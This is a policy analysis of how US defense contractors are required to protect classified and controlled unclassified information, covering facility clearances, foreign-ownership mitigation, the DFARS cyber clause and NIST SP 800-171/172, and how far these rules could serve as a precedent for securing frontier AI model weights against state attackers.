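# US Defense Contractor Security Rules as a Precedent for Frontier AI Developers

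## Who the defense industrial base is and what it must protect

The US defense industrial base is the group of companies and universities that supply the military. It includes large prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, and several tiers of subcontractors below them, some with only a handful of staff. Many of these firms keep sensitive government information on their own premises and computers, and foreign governments try to steal it. Federal law therefore requires them to take security measures that companies in most other industries would decide on for themselves. The Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) writes most of these requirements into its contracts.

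### The companies and the information they hold

In September 2025 the Defense Department estimated that its newest cybersecurity rule would affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, reports that from the rule's fourth year the estimate includes every entity that won a department contract in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. The estimate is therefore closer to a count of all suppliers than to a count of firms with sensitive information to protect.

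A company's security obligations depend on the grade of information it holds. The lowest grade is federal contract information, which is material not meant for public release that the government provides, or that a company produces for the government, under a contract. Any company that receives it must meet 15 basic security requirements.

The next level up is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which law or policy requires its holders to protect. A typical example is a technical drawing of a weapon part. Defense contractors that handle CUI must meet the 110 requirements in SP 800-171, a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the department's verification system, estimates that 8,350 medium and large entities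 would need an outside assessment against those requirements. The estimate leaves out small firms, which make up about two-thirds of the base, so the number of companies that hold CUI must be considerably higher.

Classified information is the top grade and is itself divided into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A company may see it only after the government has cleared both the company and the individual employees. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears and inspects most of these "cleared contractors" and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems in industry, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

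The 12,500 cleared facilities include headquarters, divisions, subsidiaries and branch offices, so one company can account for several. Some keep no classified material on site. Even if each facility were a separate company, they would make up less than 4 percent of the 337,000. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the binding rulebook for classified work in industry, applies both to one-person businesses with a single classified contract and to some of the largest companies in the country.

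The three grades acquired their rules at different times. Until the 1990s an estimated 21 agencies each set their own terms for classified work, so a contractor might need one type of safe for one agency's document and a different type for another's. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in 1990, and a 1993 executive order replaced the separate schemes with the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). Agencies were still using more than 100 different markings for unclassified information when a 2010 executive order created the single category of CUI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) traces the core cyber requirements to 2016, when the Defense Department amended its contract rules to require contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information and notify the department of intrusions. The contract term that requires this, DFARS 252.204-7012, is called "the cyber clause"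 below. For several years the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In 2019 it announced CMMC, a system of graded assessments, so that it would no longer rely on their word alone.

### What a foreign intelligence service can do

GAO reports that in 2023 DCSA identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that likely involved foreign entities trying to get classified information and technology out of US industry. Besides hacking, GAO lists threats from insiders, the exploitation of business relationships and universities, and interference with supply chains.

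Criminals can do some of these things too, such as bribing a clerk or buying a software exploit. The most detailed public attempt to identify where states' abilities exceed those of criminals is a study of how to protect AI systems from theft by RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization. The study lists 38 ways to attack a company. Experts in security and AI estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely one operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight of the methods came out as likely infeasible for everyone up to and including major criminal groups, but feasible for states.

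Leading states have an advantage partly because they can stockpile "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Criminals find or buy them one at a time, while leading states can hold large numbers, along with techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge. A state that has already paid for an exploit can use it again on the next target for very little. Security teams often ask what it would cost to break in, and may wrongly conclude that an attacker would not bother because the attack would require a $500,000 exploit.

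A state can also combine methods that a criminal would struggle to assemble, such as placing a candidate in a job, extorting an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, or picking up the signals that electronic hardware leaks. It may also buy a stake in the company. The rules for classified work treat this risk separately, as foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which means a foreign interest has power over a company that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work. A state can also wait for results, because it does not need any single operation to make a profit.

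An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded attacker, usually a state, that pursues one target for months or years. Most APTs operate for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. Many of the national security experts its researchers interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counts of known breaches therefore underestimate the threat, especially from the best attackers. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, and the experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do. The feasibility scores show only the rough center of expert opinion.

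### Frontier AI developers and RAND's security levels

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most discussion of theft concerns the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

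People look to defense contractors as a model for frontier AI developers because they are the nearest existing case of private companies that hold things foreign intelligence services want and already work under federal rules written for that reason. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) uses the NISP and the cyber clause as two of its seven case studies, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes that DCSA help design the screening of AI companies' staff.

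Much of this discussion uses the five security levels from RAND's 2024 study, which defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures in RAND's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; basic staff training |
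| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | NIST SP 800-171 and, in future, CMMC Level 3; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage for weights; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
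| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, while one at SL5 need only plausibly do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would likely take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centers at that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scale to the research ideas behind a model, which are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

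The table also shows where RAND's researchers placed the defense rules. SP 800-171, the list that contractors with CUI must follow, and the highest level of CMMC both appear at SL3, a level meant to protect against criminals and insiders. The benchmark calls for protection like that of the most sensitive classified information only at SL5. If the placement is right, a contractor could meet every requirement for unclassified information and still be unready for an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency. It would not even have reached SL3, because SP 800-171 is only one of dozens of measures at that level. The placement is a judgment, though, and RAND presents its benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a standard for certification.

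### Four ways to assign responsibility for an attacker

If a foreign intelligence service breaks into a company that has spent heavily on security, whether the company failed in its duty depends on how the rule's drafters assigned responsibility. Mitch and colleagues divide security requirements into prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed ones, and treat reporting separately, as a means of checking compliance. For the narrower question of who is responsible when the attacker is a state, a division into four approaches is more useful, though most real rules mix them.

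Regulators can specify the adversary that a company must be able to withstand, as RAND's scale does, and the company has to prepare for that adversary even if it would never have chosen to. This gives organizations a common standard, without which, RAND argues, they reach wildly different ideas of what robust security requires. It is hard, however, to determine which measures would stop a specified adversary. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company and its inspector could disagree just as widely in good faith. Under a risk-informed rule, the company instead assesses the threats it faces and scales its defenses to match, so it largely decides which adversaries to prepare for.

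Prescribing measures avoids that argument. The 15 requirements for federal contract information and the 110 for CUI are both lists, and DCSA (2026) similarly sets out minimum standards for the insider threat programs that cleared contractors must run. The company is responsible for doing what is on the list. If it does and a foreign intelligence service still gets in, whoever wrote the list is responsible for the failure. Companies can find this easier, and one security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the NISP's rules were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. The common complaint is that firms do what is listed and stop thinking, which is a bigger problem when the adversary adapts.

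A regulator can instead require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. The federal program for high-risk chemical plants did this until its legal authority lapsed in 2023. It set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft, and each plant met them in its own way. Under this approach, the company bears the risk of choosing badly, and the regulator needs enough skilled people to judge each plan. Some defense rules appear to require a result but actually prescribe the means. The cyber clause requires "adequate security", but contractors provide it by implementing the 110 measures. Against the strongest attackers, a required result may also be impossible to achieve. If RAND was right in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, no company could have complied with a law requiring it to keep out every top-priority state operation.

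The remaining approach is to require reporting and cooperation. Employees with clearances must report foreign contacts and foreign travel, contractors must report cyber incidents, and both cleared contractors and those with CUI must admit government inspectors. A company has to notice and report suspicious activity, but it does not have to defeat a foreign intelligence service by itself. An agency that collects the reports can see, for example, that five firms received the same odd job application, which none of them could know alone. But employees can report only what they see, and an APT may sit in a network for years before anyone detects it.

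## How contractors with access to classified information are secured

The manual for classified work in industry, 32 CFR Part 117, relies mostly on listed measures and on reporting. It applies to a company from the time a customer proposes it for a clearance until that clearance ends. Where practicable, contractors must give classified information the same level of protection that the executive branch does. Five federal agencies share authority over the program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the day-to-day work for the Defense Department and for other agencies that have agreements with it. The Defense Department counted 33 such agencies in 2020.

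### Sponsorship and the security agreement

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the current federal regulation, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a government customer or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor it and show that the company needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Even a company whose technology foreign intelligence services badly want cannot get a clearance unless an agency or a cleared contractor has a reason to share classified information with it.

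This approval is usually called a facility clearance, although it applies to the legal entity, not a building. The company must exist under US law, operate in the United States or its territories, have a record of integrity and lawful conduct, and have enough cleared staff to run its security program. DCSA can also refuse a company it judges to be under too much foreign influence, or to pose an unacceptable risk to national security for any other reason, so it has wide discretion. A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see the classified material.

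The company also signs a security agreement with DCSA, DD Form 441, in which it promises to follow the manual and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The contract itself contains a security clause and DD Form 254, on which the customer specifies which parts of the work are classified and how to handle them. The customer can add stricter requirements than the manual's.

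A company therefore takes on the manual's duties only if it chooses to do classified work, and it can later leave, provided it returns its classified material or disposes of it as DCSA instructs.

### Managers and staff

Every cleared company must fill three security positions. The senior management official is accountable for the facility and cannot delegate that accountability. The facility security officer supervises the protective measures, and the insider threat program senior official runs the program to detect employees who might betray secrets. Under the eCFR's *Procedures*, one person can hold more than one of these posts, which helps small firms. Each official must normally be a US citizen and must hold a personal clearance at the same level as the company's.

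Majority owners go on a list of key managers, along with anyone else who has power over the company's management or its classified contracts. DCSA may require them to obtain clearances too. If it doesn't, the board passes a resolution that formally excludes them from access to classified information.

An ordinary employee with a clearance must still sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing classified information. The company must also decide that the employee needs that particular information for the job. Companies may request only the clearances the work requires and may not build up a reserve of cleared people.

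To apply for a clearance, the employee proves citizenship, gives fingerprints and fills in a questionnaire, the SF 86. The security officer may check the answers for completeness but may not use them for anything else inside the company. One grade of background investigation covers Confidential and Secret information, and another covers Top Secret information and the most sensitive intelligence. Investigators use automated record checks where possible and interviews where necessary, and some agencies also require a polygraph. Automated checks can continue after the person starts work, so the government can learn of a problem before the next full investigation.

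Employees who are not US citizens can get only a limited form of access, and only rarely. The Department of Defense grants it only when a specific contract urgently requires a person's unusual skills and no qualified citizen is readily available. It never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. A company with many foreign staff can still take classified work, but it has to keep nearly all of those employees away from that work.

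### Foreign owners

A company can be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) even if the foreign interest has not yet used its power. Companies disclose their foreign ties on a form, the SF 328, when they first seek a clearance and again when the answers change significantly. DCSA then weighs the size and source of the foreign interest, the sensitivity of the information, the company's record of compliance, and any record of espionage against US targets.

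A company can come under foreign influence even without foreign shareholders if it owes money to a foreign lender or depends on foreign customers for much of its income. DCSA can then accept remedies such as rewriting the loan, finding other sources of income, or physically separating the part of the company that does classified work.

When the foreign interest does own shares, the remedy depends mainly on how much power the shares give it. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a remedy can become necessary when the stake is 5 percent or more.

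| Foreign owner's position | Remedy | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board identifies the owner, certifies that it can keep the owner away from classified information, and renews the certification every year |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
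| Control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority; access to the most sensitive information may need a special government finding |
| Control | Proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens approved by the government exercise the owner's votes |
| Control | Voting trust | The owner transfers legal title to its shares to cleared US trustees |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* illustrates the lower steps with a British shareholder who owns 10 percent and has no board seat, and a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent and has a seat. Suppose a US maker of radar software does Top Secret work, and a Danish corporation buys 10 percent of its voting stock without gaining any say over the board. The company updates its SF 328 and the board passes a resolution, but little else changes.

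The Danish corporation then raises its stake to 25 percent and gains the right to name a director. The company signs a security control agreement and appoints an outside director, who must live in the United States and have no earlier ties to the company or the shareholder. It also sets up a government security committee, a permanent board committee of outside directors and cleared company officers. The facility security officer advises this committee, and management cannot replace that officer without the committee chair's agreement.

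At this stage DCSA also approves a plan for keeping foreign staff and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see, using special badges, escorts or separate work areas as needed. A further plan may separate the company's networks and email from the shareholder's. The committee's chair reports to DCSA every year on compliance, including any violations, and DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. The agreement does not limit the classified work the company can do.

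Next, the Danish corporation opens talks to buy 60 percent. The company has to tell DCSA when the talks begin. It also has to propose a remedy and supply the draft purchase, loan and shareholder agreements. DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* warns that failing to report such talks could harm the company's clearance. If the company negotiates a remedy in good faith and there is no sign that secrets are at risk, its clearance can stay in force in the meantime. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions, examines the deal at the same time. If DCSA and the parties cannot agree on a remedy, DCSA can recommend that the committee open a full investigation.

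The new owner now has to decide how much control it is willing to give up. Under a special security agreement, it can put its own people on the board and take part in running the business, but the company's Top Secret work then generally requires a national interest determination, a government finding that the company's access is consistent with US national security. If the work involves sensitive intelligence, nuclear weapons data or communications security, the agency in charge of that information must also agree.

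A proxy agreement removes these limits, but the owner gives up nearly all its influence. The proxy holders sit on the board and vote the Danish shares as they see fit. The owner still receives the financial benefits and can keep a veto over a few decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or filing for bankruptcy. A buyer that wanted the firm for its profits might accept this, but one that wanted to combine the two engineering teams probably would not.

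### Premises, inspections and loss of clearance

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval from DCSA to store classified material, for example in safes that meet a federal specification or, for items too bulky for a safe, in a specially protected area. DCSA must also authorize any computer system before the company uses it for classified work, and the company appoints a cleared manager to oversee the system's security.

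DCSA then reviews each company's security program at intervals that depend on risk. It usually gives notice but can arrive unannounced. Inspectors can examine every area and container under the company's control and interview employees in private. A company that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance. Between visits, the company inspects itself at least once a year and keeps the written findings for DCSA. The senior management official certifies each year that the inspection took place and that the company corrected the problems it found.

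If a company does not meet security requirements, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from bidding on or winning new classified contracts. Existing work can continue if the customer agrees, so a supplier's security problem does not have to stop a military program. If the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance. Revocation could end a business that depends on classified contracts, but it would do much less harm to one with large commercial sales.

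### Duties aimed at foreign intelligence services

Some measures make sense mainly because a foreign intelligence service may be trying to recruit the staff, whereas most of those described so far would also hinder an ordinary thief. The insider threat program gathers and connects signs that an employee might betray secrets. These signs can come from security, cybersecurity and personnel records, which different departments might otherwise never compare. Cleared employees take training on how adversaries recruit insiders and how to recognize and report the warning signs, before they first see anything classified and every year after that.

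Under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the most serious reports go to the FBI. A contractor that learns of actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its sites must promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office and a copy to DCSA.

Contractors must report suspicious contacts to DCSA. These include any attempt to get classified information without authorization, or to draw information out of a cleared employee, whatever the nationality of the person asking. Contractors must also report any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting an employee. *Reporting the Threat*, a DCSA guide written for an earlier edition of the manual, describes timely reporting by industry as the agency's primary tool for identifying and countering foreign collection efforts.

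Contractors must also report adverse information about their cleared staff, meaning anything that casts doubt on a person's integrity or ability to protect secrets, but they may not pass on rumor. Because companies might fear being sued over these reports, the manual cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 appeals court decision, and later cases, under which a contractor may not be liable for defamation over a required report. A company also cannot avoid reporting by letting the employee leave quietly, because the duty continues after the employment ends.

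When a company suspects that classified information has gone missing or reached the wrong person, it must start an inquiry immediately and report promptly if it confirms the suspicion. It must immediately report any cyber incident on a classified system, describe the attacker's method, and hand over a sample of any malicious software it has isolated. The Defense Department can then ask for access to equipment, but only to find out what information created by or for the department, if any, the intruder took.

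Employees have their own reporting duties. The 2020 version of the manual applied SEAD 3, a government-wide directive, to everyone cleared through the program. Under the directive, they must report foreign contacts and travel, and get approval before private trips abroad. Contractors under the Defense Department had until August 2022 to start reporting travel.

The agencies use these reports to judge whether the employee poses a threat, which gives employees a reason not to report. Someone who has had an awkward approach from a stranger at a conference abroad may worry, rightly or wrongly, that they will lose their clearance if they report it.

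### What the government supplies and who is responsible

The government gives cleared companies help they could not easily provide for themselves. It investigates their staff and decides who is eligible for access to classified information. DCSA briefs new facility security officers and supplies training material on current threats, and senior managers can receive classified reports on who is targeting their work. The FBI and DCSA take reports of suspected spying as part of their counterintelligence support, and the Defense Department can do its own forensic analysis after an intrusion.

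This help also affects who is responsible when an attack succeeds. The main duties fit the four approaches from the previous section as follows.

| Duty | Approach |
| --- | --- |
| Protect all classified information the company holds | Required result |
| Appoint security officials, train staff, inspect itself every year | Listed measures |
| Obtain clearances for staff and approval for storage and computer systems | Listed measures, with the government deciding whether they are met |
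| Prevent foreign owners from reaching secrets | Required result, with DCSA approving the means |
| Run an insider threat program | Listed measures, with reporting |
| Report contacts, suspected espionage, losses and travel; admit inspectors | Reporting and cooperation |

None of these duties requires a contractor to prove that its defenses would stop a specific adversary, such as a particular country's intelligence service. Senior managers do have to consider threat reporting in their decisions, and DCSA considers espionage records when it reviews foreign owners. But the government decides what protection each level of classification needs, so it accepts much of the risk of misjudging the adversary.

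The duty to protect all classified information looks stricter than this on paper, but the manual's procedure after a loss mostly concerns conduct. In its final report, the company names whoever was primarily responsible and indicates whether that person deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent, or has shown a pattern of carelessness. None of these descriptions would fit if a skilled foreign intelligence service defeated a company whose staff had done everything correctly.

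### Delay and new entrants

Reviewing a contractor's foreign ownership and negotiating a remedy commonly take 40 weeks or more, according to MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), which the nonprofit prepared under a government contract. Final approval of the agreements and their supporting plans can take from many months to years.

Reliable current figures for ordinary facility and personnel clearances are harder to find. MITRE left the vetting of individuals out of its study because the government was already reforming it. The rules let DCSA shorten the wait by granting a company an interim clearance, or by giving an employee temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, while the full investigation continues. Agencies are also supposed to accept each other's investigations, but companies told MITRE that agencies often do not.

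MITRE collected its evidence between July and November 2025 through interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. It attributes its findings to the experiences of 6,734 companies, but only 105 organizations took part, and the other 6,629 are companies represented by the participating security firms and industry councils. MITRE deliberately focused on industry's view and interviewed only a few government officials. The study is therefore good evidence of what contractors find difficult, but weaker evidence that the delays are unnecessary.

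New companies have trouble even getting into the queue because they need a sponsor, and government customers are often unwilling to sponsor them or do not understand how. Customers could sponsor a company while it is still preparing a bid, but they rarely issue the DD Form 254 that early. The company may also need an approved room to read a classified request for proposals, and it has little reason to build one before winning a contract. Large contractors already have the clearances, the rooms and staff who know the forms, so slow procedures protect them from competition, whether or not anyone intends that.

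Companies also complained that DCSA made decisions with a "checklist mentality" and that its guidance varied by region. MITRE reports that one space company was told to build two launchpads, one for commercial payloads and one for the government's, because of a concern that commercial launches would get priority. The company replied that nobody would build two identical pads for the same rocket. This is the company's account, but it shows how an inspector who does not understand the technology can ask for something expensive that adds little security.

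Foreign-owned companies also reported that filling in and maintaining the SF 328 can take months, and that some procurement officials treat any foreign ownership as a danger, even after DCSA has approved a remedy. MITRE recommended that DCSA staff learn more about venture capital and private equity, which suggests that the agency can struggle to work out who influences a company with many layers of investors. That would weaken security as well as cause delays, because a foreign intelligence service could use those layers to hide its influence over a contractor.

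MITRE found that the problems came mostly from how agencies interpreted and carried out the rules, and rarely from gaps in law or basic policy. Its 155 recommendations include more automation, earlier sponsorship and more shared classified workspace. MITRE also recommends letting trusted companies certify their own additional sites for interim eligibility, with a DCSA audit within two years. This would be faster, but the government would rely on companies' word for longer, a practice the Defense Department decided to end for unclassified information when it created CMMC.

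MITRE also called for a full study of whether the current approach to foreign ownership works and is worth its cost. It is surprising that this basic question is still unanswered, since the program dates from 1993.

### Extending the ownership review to unclassified contracts

Section 847 of the 2020 defense authorization act would extend FOCI review to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. As of December 2025, the Defense Department was still preparing to implement it. MITRE found that the department had not defined "exceeding $5M" and that companies had interpreted it differently. Companies also lacked guidance on when the review would happen and how the requirement would pass from government buyers to prime contractors and then to subcontractors.

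MITRE recommended treating companies with a clearance in good standing as already qualified, including those with an approved remedy for foreign ownership. It also recommended letting DCSA's regional and field officers close simple cases without further review. Without changes like these, Section 847 could bring many companies that have never held a clearance into a process that already commonly takes 40 weeks or more.

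## The cyber clause for sensitive unclassified information

Most defense suppliers never see classified information, so the manual for cleared contractors does not apply to them. Their main duty to guard against hackers comes from the cyber clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The DFARS is the Defense Department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general purchasing rules for federal agencies. The clause requires contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information, report intrusions, and help the department investigate them. Cleared contractors have the same duties on their unclassified networks.

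The current wording comes from the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July 2026 instruction to government buyers.

### When the clause applies

Buyers put the clause in every defense contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, such as standard office laptops. Many companies therefore have the clause in their contracts but hold no information that it protects. The clause's security requirements apply only to unclassified computer systems that process, store or transmit "covered defense information".

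This term includes technical information that has a military or space use and whose distribution the government restricts. It also includes every other category of CUI, as the final rule in the Federal Register (2016) confirmed. The information must also be connected to a Defense Department contract, either because the department identified it as sensitive and gave it to the company, or because the company collected, developed, used or stored it to carry out the contract.

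Companies can easily overlook covered defense information that they produced themselves. Suppose a machine shop receives a marked drawing of a missile fin, and an engineer uses it to write instructions for a cutting machine. The instructions are probably covered too, even though nobody at the department has seen or marked them.

The clause does not cover a design that a company developed for commercial customers and does not use in any defense contract, even if a foreign intelligence service might want it. It also does not cover fundamental research. If a contracting officer determines in writing that a university project is fundamental research, the project by definition cannot involve covered defense information.

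The duty to report intrusions is slightly broader than the duty to protect information. The government designates some supplies and services as critical for moving or sustaining the armed forces. A contractor that provides them must report any cyber incident that affects its ability to do so, even if the intruder never accessed a protected file. An example is an attack that disables the scheduling system of an airline that carries troops.

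### "Adequate security" and the 110 requirements

The clause defines adequate security as measures "commensurate with the consequences and probability of loss". On that definition alone, a company with missile guidance data would need much stronger protection than one with drawings of a truck bracket, but the clause sets the same minimum for both. Each must implement NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (2020), on its own internal systems.

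The 110 requirements fall into 14 families, from access control to physical protection. Companies must, for example, use multifactor authentication for network access, keep logs of system activity, scan for known vulnerabilities, screen people before giving them access to CUI, escort visitors, and wipe or destroy storage media before disposal. Most of this is ordinary good practice, but it can be a lot of work for a small manufacturer whose computers mainly run machine tools.

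A contractor can ask the department's chief information officer to agree that a requirement does not apply, or that another measure is equally effective. It might ask this for an old milling machine whose controller cannot run modern security software. The request must be in writing, and a bidder that wants an exception from the start must get a decision before the department awards the contract. A company can reuse an earlier approval by giving the contracting officer a copy.

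The 110 requirements are a minimum. A contractor must add further measures when it "reasonably determines" that it may need them, for instance because conditions have changed or it has found a particular weakness. A company that learned a foreign intelligence service was targeting it would struggle to argue that it needed no further measures. But this part of the clause is much harder to enforce than the 110 requirements, because the contractor makes the determination and inspectors have no list of further measures to check it against.

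It is also somewhat unclear which edition of SP 800-171 a bidder promises to follow. The clause once required whichever version was in effect when the government issued the solicitation. An earlier deviation, which ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* summarizes, required Revision 2 instead. NIST has since published Revision 3. The July 2026 clause specifies Revision 2, but DFARS 252.204-7008, a companion term that bidders accept when they submit an offer, still refers to the version in effect at the time. Under a literal reading, a company could promise Revision 3 in its offer and then sign a contract that requires Revision 2. In practice, the department's cover memo resolves the question by naming Revision 2 as the baseline.

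### Cloud services and subcontractors

A contractor that stores covered defense information with an outside cloud provider must ensure that the provider meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. The provider must also comply with the clause's terms on reporting incidents, handing over malware, preserving evidence and giving investigators access. A contractor could therefore break the rules by putting a controlled drawing in an ordinary file-sharing account, even one with excellent security, because the provider may never have agreed to those terms. If the contractor instead runs a cloud service on the government's behalf, a separate clause sets the security requirements.

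A contractor must put the cyber clause into any subcontract that involves covered defense information or operationally critical support, and may change only the names of the parties. The subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. The duties can therefore reach a firm several tiers down that has never dealt with the department directly.

The company that subcontracts the work decides whether the information its supplier needs still counts as covered, and consults the contracting officer if necessary. It can sometimes avoid passing on the clause by sharing less information. For example, a supplier of standard bolts may need only their dimensions, not a drawing of the whole assembly. This spares the supplier the cost of compliance and leaves fewer copies for a foreign intelligence service to steal.

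A prime contractor must get its subcontractors to agree to the same terms, and must require them to notify it of requests for exceptions and give it the reference numbers of any incident reports. The clause itself does not require the prime to inspect their networks.

### What the 2026 overhaul changed

The government has been rewriting its purchasing rules since 2025 to keep only what statute or sound procurement requires. Agencies are introducing the new text through class deviations, under which buyers follow it instead of the published regulation until formal rulemaking is complete. The cyber clause kept its number, but several related rules moved.

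| Subject | Old location | Current location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cyber clause | DFARS 252.204-7012 | Same number |
| Policy on protecting covered defense information | DFARS subpart 204.73 | DFARS 240.370 |
| Rule on reported incidents and fault | DFARS 204.7302(d) | DFARS 240.370-3(d) |
| The 15 basic requirements for federal contract information | FAR 52.204-21 | FAR 52.240-93 |
| Government assessments against SP 800-171 | DFARS 252.204-7019 and 7020 | DFARS 252.240-7997 |

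The 15 basic requirements stayed the same despite their new number, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. The wording of the fault rule barely changed, with "must not" replacing "shall not".

Readers can easily find the wrong version because the published regulation still contains *Subpart 204.73* with its old cross-references. *Why the RFO Ended DFARS 7019 and 7020*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Summit 7, points out that replaced clauses remain in the code even though deviations changed them on February 1, 2026.

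In July 2026 the department also suspended the next phase of CMMC, which changed how it checks compliance. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Pauses CMMC Phase 2 Implementation* explains that contractors must still comply with the cyber clause and SP 800-171 Revision 2.

### Which attackers the requirements can stop

The clause does not specify an adversary that a contractor must be able to withstand. The best evidence of the intended protection is the design of SP 800-171, which NIST says is meant to protect the confidentiality of CUI. NIST started from its security baseline for federal systems whose loss would cause "moderate" harm, then removed measures that did not directly serve confidentiality or that it expected companies to take anyway.

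"Moderate" here means that a loss would have serious effects, while "high" means severe or catastrophic ones. The rating describes the harm, not the attacker's skill. A single drawing of a weapon part may well deserve a moderate rating, but a foreign intelligence service that steals thousands of drawings from dozens of suppliers can do far more harm than the rating of any one file suggests.

Because SP 800-171 focuses on confidentiality, it requires a company to protect the confidentiality of its backups but does not require the company to make any. An attacker who wanted to halt production of a missile part would face fewer obstacles than one who wanted to copy its design.

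NIST wrote SP 800-172 to address APTs. It supplements SP 800-171 for CUI connected to critical programs or especially valuable assets, and covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality (NIST, 2019). The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, links APTs to states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

SP 800-172 combines three strategies, and many of its requirements serve more than one. The examples below come from the first edition, published in February 2021.

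| Strategy | Purpose | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penetration-resistant architecture | Make it hard to get in or move around | Have two people authorize critical operations; isolate sensitive systems; make devices prove their identity before they connect |
| Damage-limiting operations | Find intruders and restrict what they can do | Run a security operations center; search for intruders who have evaded the existing defenses; keep a response team ready to deploy |
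| Resilience | Keep working under attack and recover | Rebuild systems from a trusted copy; vary components so that one piece of malware cannot infect them all; mislead attackers about the network |

The two documents differ most in how far they prepare a company for an intruder who gets in. Under SP 800-171, a company scans for known vulnerabilities and fixes them. Scanning does little against a zero-day, because the scanner has nothing to look for. Under SP 800-172, the company also assumes that someone may already be inside, and assigns skilled people to search for them. It requires a second person to approve critical operations, which limits what an attacker can do with one administrator's stolen password.

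NIST wrote the enhanced requirements in SP 800-172 for agencies to place in contracts, and each agency chooses which ones to use. The cyber clause does not require any of them. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026. Pillitteri and Ross do not expect agencies to select every requirement, and advise them to choose based on their missions and ongoing risk assessments. For most defense contractors, the enhanced requirements would apply only through the highest level of CMMC, whose timetable the department has suspended.

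SP 800-172 also no longer matches the clause. Its 2026 edition supplements Revision 3 of SP 800-171, while the clause still requires Revision 2. An agency that wanted the newest defenses against APTs would be adding them to a set of requirements its contractors do not have to follow.

The clause also covers fewer methods of spying than the rules for classified work do. It defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks, so it does not require a company to report an employee who carries paper drawings out of the building. SP 800-171 requires companies to screen staff and train them to notice insider threats. But the clause does not require a review of foreign owners, or require employees to report suspicious contacts or foreign travel. A foreign intelligence service that found the network too well defended could try to recruit an engineer or buy into the company, and the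 clause would do little to stop it.

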